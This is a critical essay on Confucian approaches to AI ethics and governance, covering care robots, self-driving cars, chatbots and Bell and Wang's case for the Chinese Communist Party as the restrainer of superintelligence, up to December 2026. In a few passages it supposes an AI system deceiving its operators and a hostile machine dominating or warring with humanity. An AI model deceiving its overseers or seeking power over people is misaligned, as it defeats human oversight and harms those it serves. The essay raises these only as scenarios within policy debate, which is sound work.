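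Zhu suggests that this value might lie in what a deferring car could teach a reckless driver, and in the moral hierarchy the default would create, with considerate drivers above selfish ones. This is doubtful, because if every car has to yield, a selfish owner's car behaves like a considerate owner's, and nobody can tell which owner deserves to rank higher. Yielding is a virtue in a person partly because the person could have pushed ahead. Compulsory deference may still make traffic calmer, and people who travel in calm traffic may become calmer themselves, but they would do so through habit rather than by exercising virtue.

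Mitter (2020), in *Do hierarchies lead to a stronger society?*, a review for the *Financial Times*, reports Bell and Wang's view in the chapter that Silicon Valley's plans for cars that read their owners' preferences assume the American norm of individual car ownership. Drivers in China or Japan may be more willing to share cars. Designers could also programme cars in a Confucian way to travel more slowly and keep traffic flowing, putting safety above anyone's wish to drive near the speed limit. Sharing would make personal settings less appealing, since a car with fifty users has no single owner whose preferences it could follow. Mitter adds that anyone who has seen rush hour in Shanghai may doubt how Confucian its drivers are. But bad drivers strengthen the case for a common rule, because it would matter much less who chose the settings if drivers already deferred to one another.

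### Zhu's two theses

Zhu's 2023 article turns these cases into a general approach to AI ethics. Zhu begins from a practical problem with robots that follow moral rules. Rules have exceptions, and a robot working in varied settings would have to search and revise a vast number of them while doing its job. Approaches based on virtue avoid this but give designers little guidance. Zhu therefore looks to relationships, and derives two theses from Bell and Wang:

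1. AI systems are merely tools and rank below humans.
2. People should assess AI systems by whether they help humans fulfil the obligations of their social roles.

In the second thesis, an AI system is a mediator, something that shapes how people relate to one another. Zhu recommends that engineers first work out what a good relationship between an ageing parent and an adult child looks like in a particular culture, and then design a robot to support it.

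The two theses are compatible if the first concerns what people owe to a machine and the second concerns what the machine does to people. A letter, for example, can mend a friendship even though nobody owes the letter anything. Without this distinction the theses may seem to conflict, and Zhu does write at one point that robots "are not merely tools".

The first thesis, however, changes Bell and Wang's argument. They rank machines low because machines lack consciousness, which is a fact about the machines. Zhu draws on the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who holds that a robot's moral status depends on how it appears to people within a relationship. On that view, designers can lower a robot's standing by changing how it looks and behaves, whereas for Bell and Wang such changes would only make its low standing easier to see.

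This matters for Zhu's objection that therapeutic robots for autistic children may need to seem human. Besides visible limits, Zhu proposes a test for designers, which is that a robot should resemble a human only where the resemblance is essential to its task or to working well with people. A humanlike cleaning or assembly-line robot would fail this test, and a humanlike therapeutic robot might pass. Designers can also influence people through what the researcher Kate Darling calls framing, which includes a robot's voice, gender and background story. The second thesis is a further check on the robots that pass. A therapeutic robot that helps a child practise talking to her parents supports their relationship, but it starts to displace the parents if they leave the child's care to it.

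Zhu next objects to role ethics itself, the Confucian view that people become good by living their social roles well. Zhu cites Higgins, who worries that this view is too idealistic about families and can reinforce oppressive roles. Strong pressure to conform harms sexual minorities and anyone else who performs a role in an unusual way. Zhu's own example is a man who installs a location-tracking app because he cares about his partner's safety, and then uses it to control her.

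Zhu replies on Bell and Wang's behalf that roles may need moral limits from outside, and cites a 2018 chapter in which Bell argued that more fundamental principles must constrain roles. Such principles would also help when roles conflict. If a patient refuses her medicine, a care robot must choose between protecting her health and respecting her decision, and the relation between doctor and patient may not settle which comes first.

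This is a good reply, but if outside principles decide which roles are acceptable, the constitutive-commitments criterion cannot stand alone, and some of the individual rights it was supposed to supplement have to come first. Care for parents is an obvious place to apply those rights. In many families the work falls on a daughter or daughter-in-law who never agreed to it. A robot that relieved her of it would displace a commitment, and she might be right to welcome it. Bell and Wang could answer that the duty belongs to all the children, so the robot should free her and her brothers to share what remains, but they would then be correcting the role before protecting it.

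Zhu also asks how engineers could build robots that respect graded love. The suggested answer is that a companion robot has stronger obligations to the old person it serves than to others. It knows her routine, so its judgements about her are more reliable, and treating all old people alike would be dangerous. It might owe a stranger only limited help, such as calling the emergency services after a fall in the street.

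The advice is sensible, but the reasons for it depend more on the robot's data than on love. A robot that knew a stranger's medical history equally well would have the same grounds for helping the stranger. Giving obligations to a mere tool is also odd. They presumably belong to the people who build and own the robot, who can be partial on its behalf.

Zhu reconstructed all these replies. Bell and Wang gave their own in *Response to Critics*, which the library record for Zhu's article lists as a response to that article.

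### Chatbots, ghosts and perfect wives

Wang has since objected, in *A Confucian Critique of AI (Perpetual) Friendship* (2026), to companies that advertise chatbots as a best friend who is always there. She distinguishes negative solitude, which is a lack of social connection, from positive solitude, which is time alone that a person devotes to self-cultivation. Confucians regard positive solitude as especially important for an exemplary person.

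Wang's argument starts from a line in the classics, that an exemplary person "must be watchful over himself when he is alone". Confucians call this vigilance in solitude (*shendu*, 慎独). Only I can observe whether I help a neighbour out of kindness or to impress people, and I can examine this honestly only when I am alone and have nobody to impress. The best friendships grow out of this vigilance, because they join two people who are already committed to virtue and who help each other become more humane. A machine companion that promises its user will never be alone removes the solitude that makes sincere friendship possible, and Wang calls that promise "morally corrosive".

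This goes further than the criterion in the book. The cute robot is bad because it takes the place of the children, but Wang's chatbot could harm someone who had no friends to lose and knew it was a machine. It takes up time the user would otherwise spend alone. Making the chatbot ugly or cold would not solve this problem if people still talked to it all day.

The argument is strongest against perpetual company, as Wang's title indicates. Someone who talks to a chatbot for half an hour each evening still has plenty of time for self-examination. Television and crowded flats also leave people little solitude. A defender of chatbots might add that people can use them to examine themselves, much as they use a diary. Wang could answer that a chatbot, unlike a diary, replies, so a person who confesses to it may start performing again, choosing words to get approving replies. Her essay has less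 to offer people in negative solitude. A housebound man with no visitors already has ample time for reflection, and advice to use it better will not give him anyone to talk to.

Bella Pei Wang's University of Hong Kong staff page lists talks on two other kinds of artificial companion. In December 2025 she gave "The Uncanny Ancestor: A Confucian Critique of Ghostbots" online for Georgetown University. Ghostbots are programs that imitate the dead, often by learning from their messages. They are a difficult case for the book's criterion because a Confucian child's duties to a parent continue after the parent's death, in mourning and remembrance. A ghostbot that preserved a grandmother's stories might help her family honour her. But one that chatted every morning as if she were alive could take the place of mourning, and it might give advice in her name that she would never have given.

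Wang spoke on "Sex Robots as Perfect Confucian Wives? Which Confucianism? Whose Fantasy?" at the University of Sydney in November 2025 and again in Hong Kong in January 2026. Her subject brings back the worry about oppressive roles. If a good wife were simply an obedient one, a robot could fill the role better than any woman, since it would never disagree. But if marriage is supposed to make both partners more humane, an obedient machine cannot be a wife, and a man who practises on one may become worse at living with a person. People need to decide which account is Confucian before they apply the criterion, because they can't judge whether a machine supports or displaces a role without knowing what the role requires.

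Wang is writing a book called *Artificial Dawn: Confucian Reflections on Our Robotic Future*, according to her profile from Georgetown's Berkley Center. She may discuss some of these questions at greater length there.

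## Who should keep machines subordinate

A town can restrict care robots that weaken old people's ties to their children, and a ministry can require self-driving cars to yield, but a superintelligence might be beyond the control of either. Towards the end of *Just Hierarchy* (pp. 199–204), Bell and Wang ask who could keep such a machine subordinate. They answer that it will take a strong state, which is much easier to defend than their further claim that the Chinese Communist Party is the best candidate.

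### From superintelligence to the Party

Bell and Wang's political argument is about the long term, the only period in which they fear a catastrophe. They write that to stay dominant then, humans will need "a strong and capable pro-human organization" that acts for the large majority of people (p. 186, in Zhu's quotation). Marx would have disagreed, because he saw the state as a tool one class uses to hold down another and expected it to wither away once classes had disappeared. Bell and Wang reply that a classless society would still need a state to hold down its machines.

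Bell and Wang then compare two candidates, Silicon Valley companies and the Chinese Communist Party. The companies exist to make a profit, so they will probably fight any government that tries to regulate them. The Party does not seek profit and "is supposed to serve the people" (p. 204). Bell and Wang want China to regulate its own research first so that other countries will follow. This follows the Confucian idea of exemplary leadership, in which a ruler or state wins followers by its own good conduct.

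Bell and Wang think the Chinese Communist Party will have to regulate AI research abroad as well as at home, because they don't expect its example to be enough. If China wins the race for AI by 2030 but regulates only at home while Google and others carry on, they write, its victory will be "Pyrrhic". In the book's closing lines, which Peter Gordon quotes in the Asian Review of Books, they imagine a last war between the Party and a hostile machine built by Google, and say that in that case "we need to pray for the victory of the CCP".

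Gordon called this a through-the-looking-glass view of the world. In *Daniel A Bell replies*, a letter to the same magazine, Bell objected that the lines sound absurd without the argument that precedes them, and he restated the argument more cautiously. Ideally, people from different cultures would agree on the goals and limits of AI research and enforce them worldwide. Bell and Wang doubt that this is realistic, so they propose the Party as a second-best leader, "if and only if" it is seriously committed to Marxist and communist values. Bell adds that it should be committed to Confucian values of social harmony as well.

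The closing lines contain no such condition, and the war they describe is not a reason to favor the Party in particular. If a machine were about to enslave everyone, people should hope for whoever was fighting it to win, whether that was the Party, the Pentagon or a group of Google engineers. It is harder to decide which human institution to trust earlier, when several could still prevent the war.

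### How strong a state, and over whom

Bell and Wang seem right that Marx's followers would have to keep something very like a state to keep machines subordinate. A Marxist might object that this misunderstands the withering away of the state. Friedrich Engels expected the "administration of things" to replace government over people, and looking after machines sounds like the administration of things. But a regulator would also have to stop people from building dangerous machines, by force if necessary, because people in a classless society could still be ambitious, curious or careless.

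It would need the power to inspect data centres, demand records and halt the training of a system, as well as staff who understood what they were inspecting. None of this obviously requires one-party rule. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued that some technologies require or favour certain political arrangements, and Zhu thinks he would probably agree with Bell and Wang that AI calls for more centralised or even authoritarian regimes. But the United States, Britain and France all maintain the strict chain of command that nuclear weapons require, and their voters still choose the government at the top of it.

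Elections might make long-term control harder, since a new government can repeal the last one's rules. That is a fair point in favour of a party that expects to rule for decades. But such a party is also hard to correct if it adopts a bad policy, and a mistake about superintelligence could be permanent.

A state that is strong at home cannot stop a laboratory abroad. The argument here conflicts with the book's chapter on international relations. As Chen explains, Bell and Wang favour two regional hierarchies because they consider a single worldwide one deeply unrealistic. But if the Party regulated research in California, it would be at the top of a worldwide hierarchy, at least for AI. Bell's ideal of a global agreement avoids this problem, because states can enforce common limits without deferring to a single state.

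A related difficulty is whom the Party would serve. The "large majority of people" on page 186 has to include people outside China, which has less than a fifth of the world's population. In their Palladium essay, Bell and Wang say that nobody can expect powerful states to act mainly in the interests of others, so they ask only that relations between strong and weak states benefit both. A Party that served the Chinese people perfectly could therefore still impose AI rules that favoured China.

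### Companies and the Party

Bell and Wang judge AI companies by their expected behaviour, but the Party by its official purpose. A fair comparison would apply the same standard to both. AI companies also have noble official purposes. OpenAI's stated mission, for example, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. If critics may doubt that mission because the company wants revenue, they may also doubt the Party's commitment to "serve the people" because the Party wants to stay in power, since an organisation can have harmful aims without seeking profit.

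The candidates are also mismatched, because China has profit-seeking AI companies too and American companies operate under a government. The real comparison is between two combinations of company and state. Mitter points out that others could also restrain American companies, notably the European Union, which has been among the most successful at curbing the power of American technology firms. Bell and Wang could reply that Europe can fine a company for selling a product in Europe but can't easily stop research in California. But this wouldn't favor the Party over Europe, since the Party can't easily stop that research either.

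The Party's unusual power over Chinese companies supports Bell and Wang's case. First Things quotes their prediction that the Party will ensure "that no one private company has more power than the government". If the main danger is a company that no government can control, this power is a real advantage. In his Center on National Security interview, Bell contrasted China's commitment to political leadership in regulating AI with leaving the problem to firms such as Google. He also said that regulation must involve other countries, though he found that hard to imagine in 2020.

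In their Persuasion essay, Bell and Wang say the Party must narrow the huge gap between its conduct and their ideal by becoming more humane and less repressive. For example, censors considered both "progressive" and "conservative" too politically sensitive, so they vetoed "Towards Progressive Conservatism", the subtitle Bell and Wang had proposed for the Chinese translation of their own book.

Critics think the gap between Confucian ideals and the Party's conduct is too wide for the argument to hold. David Lyle Jeffrey, reviewing the book in First Things, concludes that the people "most fit to govern" turn out to be those with the most power. He cites the arrest and dismissal of Xu Zhangrun, a Confucian philosopher at Tsinghua University who had pointed out how far the Party's conduct was from Confucian virtue. Bell and Wang themselves say that rulers who commit massive human rights abuses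 against their own people lose the moral right to govern, and with it any claim to international leadership. In Law & Liberty, Auslin finds it all too easy to apply this standard to the Party, given its bloody record.

Jeffrey's summary is unfair to Bell and Wang's intentions. They say that the task requires power and that a powerful ruler must also meet a moral standard, not that power makes a ruler fit to govern. But the moral standard must then affect who qualifies. If the Party fails it, Bell's "if and only if" excludes the Party, and the argument supports no existing organisation. If Bell and Wang would still choose the Party because nobody else is strong enough, Jeffrey is right about where their argument leads.

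The condition is also hard to test, because Party leaders profess Marxism whether or not they believe it. Even a sincere Marxist could be reckless with a technology that seemed likely to abolish drudgery, and one who longed for higher communism might be in more of a hurry to develop it than a cautious shareholder.

### Who restrains the restrainer

If the Party, or any other government, succeeded in making every machine obey, the hierarchy between humans and machines would be secure, but the hierarchy among humans could become much worse. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police officers and clerks, who can refuse an order or carry it out slowly. Machines that exist only to serve their masters would not refuse, so the better the master-slave relation worked, the less a government would need the cooperation of its own people.

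Mitter raises a current version of this worry. He thinks the scenario of a war against Google's machine distracts from the Party's existing unchecked power, which AI strengthens. His example is China's social credit system, which he says collects huge amounts of data about citizens with no independent checks. Bell told his interviewer that foreigners misunderstand these programmes, and that there is no single system, only local experiments, many of which assess officials for signs of corruption instead of ordinary citizens. Bell's account corrects an exaggeration, but local programmes also need independent checks.

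Bell and Wang distinguish between ethical dilemmas now and domination by machines later. They leave out a third possibility, that people could use obedient machines to dominate other people. This wouldn't require superintelligence, so it could happen before domination by machines.

The book proposes some limits on rulers. Bell and Wang want more deliberation and participation, and Mitter quotes them as saying "democracy is necessary to save political meritocracy in China". They rule out competitive elections for the top leaders because these would wreck the advantages of choosing officials by ability and virtue. Auslin says that leaves them with no real answer to abuse of power. Their main defences are collective leadership and selecting people likely to use power well, and he thinks Xi Jinping's rule has undermined confidence in both. Chinese law adds little protection. According to The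 Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns*, the constitution rules out any political challenge to the Party's monopoly on power.

No country has solved this problem completely. An elected president with an army of obedient machines would also be dangerous, and courts and newspapers might not be able to stop that president. But in a country with rival parties, independent judges and a free press, resistance could start in several places. Bell and Wang would have to show that the Party could provide equivalent sources of resistance from within.

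Bell's favourite evidence for a strong state is China's response to Covid-19. In his letter he admits that China made terrible mistakes at the start, but says its success in containing the virus lends some support to the case for a strong government, like the Party's, to contain malevolent technology. The lockdown of Wuhan, which began on 23 January 2020, did show remarkable state capacity.

The mistakes matter at least as much for AI. When doctors in Wuhan warned their colleagues about a dangerous new disease, the authorities accused them of spreading rumours. The mayor later said that a local government needed permission to disclose information. Bell suggests that an anti-corruption campaign involving more than a million officials had made people afraid to act. An engineer who noticed that an AI system was deceiving its operators would be in much the same position as those doctors. In their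 Persuasion essay, Bell and Wang call for professionals to be free to expose problems early. They also report that limits on speech in China have tightened since the death of Li Wenliang, the best known of the doctors.

No government wants more of a virus, but a government may also want to own a powerful AI system even if it finds the system frightening. AI would have to be contained for much longer than Covid was, because Bell and Wang want humans to stay in charge permanently. China lifted most of its Covid controls in December 2022, and infections then swept the country. The delay was still valuable because vaccines had arrived in the meantime. Delaying superintelligence could be valuable in the same way if researchers used the time to learn how to control it.

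### Leading by example in a race

Exemplary leadership works well for some problems. If China tested its systems carefully, published the results and still prospered, other governments could learn that a country can be cautious and still prosper. Foreign engineers might copy its methods, and some would probably do so even if they disliked the Party, since a good safety test works equally well in any country.

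Leading by moral example works less well when someone gains by not following. Chen asks what China should do if its neighbours refuse to accept its leadership despite its good conduct. If China ignores them, others may learn that they can defy it without consequence. If it uses economic pressure, it is no longer leading by moral example. Chen is writing about East Asia, but the problem is more serious for AI, because China could tolerate one defiant neighbour, while one defiant laboratory might be enough to build a dangerous superintelligence. Bell and Wang concede this in their remark about a Pyrrhic victory. They do not explain how the Party could regulate foreign research without an agreement or coercion.

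Wanting to win also makes it harder for a developer to set an example, especially if the race is close or the developer is behind. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival. It can run extra safety tests for up to six months and still finish first, but with a one-month lead it can run them for only one. A developer that is already behind will fall further back if it runs any extra tests, unless its rival slows down too.

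Jeffrey notes that Bell and Wang cite Vladimir Putin's prediction that the leader in AI will rule the world. A government that believes this will accept large risks to avoid coming second. An American official could turn the argument around and say that if the Party might use superintelligence to dominate everyone, the United States must win for the sake of humanity. Each side's fear of the other would then give both a reason to hurry, making the machine that Bell and Wang fear more likely.

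It is still reasonable to care who wins. If one developer were clearly careful and the other clearly reckless, the careful one should win. But outsiders would need good evidence of which was which, and secrecy and propaganda make that evidence hard to get. Limits that both sides could verify would help even if neither trusted the other. They are also closer to what Bell calls the ideal solution than to his second best.

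### The record to December 2026

China has not taken the lead in AI that the book's closing pages ask readers to assume. As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. China could still catch up by 2030, just over three years away, but for now it would have to set its example while trailing, when caution would put it at the greatest disadvantage.

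The open-weight models also make it less clear that the Party can serve as the guardian of AI. They make it harder for one American company to monopolise the technology, which Bell and Wang should welcome. But once a developer releases a model this way, neither the developer nor its government can take it back. If a future model were dangerous, the Party's power over Chinese companies would be of little use once the model had been released.

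The evidence on regulation is more favorable to Bell and Wang. Asia Society's *Picking the Rose, Leaving the Thorn* examines two sets of binding Chinese rules, on deepfakes and on online recommendation algorithms. It finds them prudent and enforceable, although they require adherence to the "correct political direction" set by the Party leadership. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) warns against the common view that such rules are meaningless because Xi and the Party can disregard them.

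The rules' defenders and critics may both be right, because a rule can bind companies firmly without binding the government that wrote it. China has shown that it can regulate its AI companies, as Bell and Wang hoped. But these two sets of rules cover online services, and a regulator worried about superintelligence would also have to control research that never reaches the public, including the state's own.

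The United States has relied more on promises. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, November 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

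Bell and Wang could say that companies accept voluntary commitments because these are weaker than laws. That may be true, and the commitments will first be seriously tested when an auditor's findings threaten a profitable product. But the accord suggests that the Party and an uncontrolled Google are not the only options, since the American government is at least trying to set terms.

China and the United States have also begun to discuss AI. Axios (September 2026), in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported plans for a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, writes that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".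 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

The Chinese phrase comes close to summarising Bell and Wang's chapter. It doesn't specify which humans should have control, and a government could honour it while using AI against its critics. The talks resemble the global agreement that Bell and Wang thought unrealistic, though on a very small scale and without any published means of inspection. Bell has said less about the Party's role recently. In his April 2026 essay, he applies Confucian and communist values to cars, carers and teachers, but mentions neither superintelligence nor a leading role for the Party in restraining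 it.
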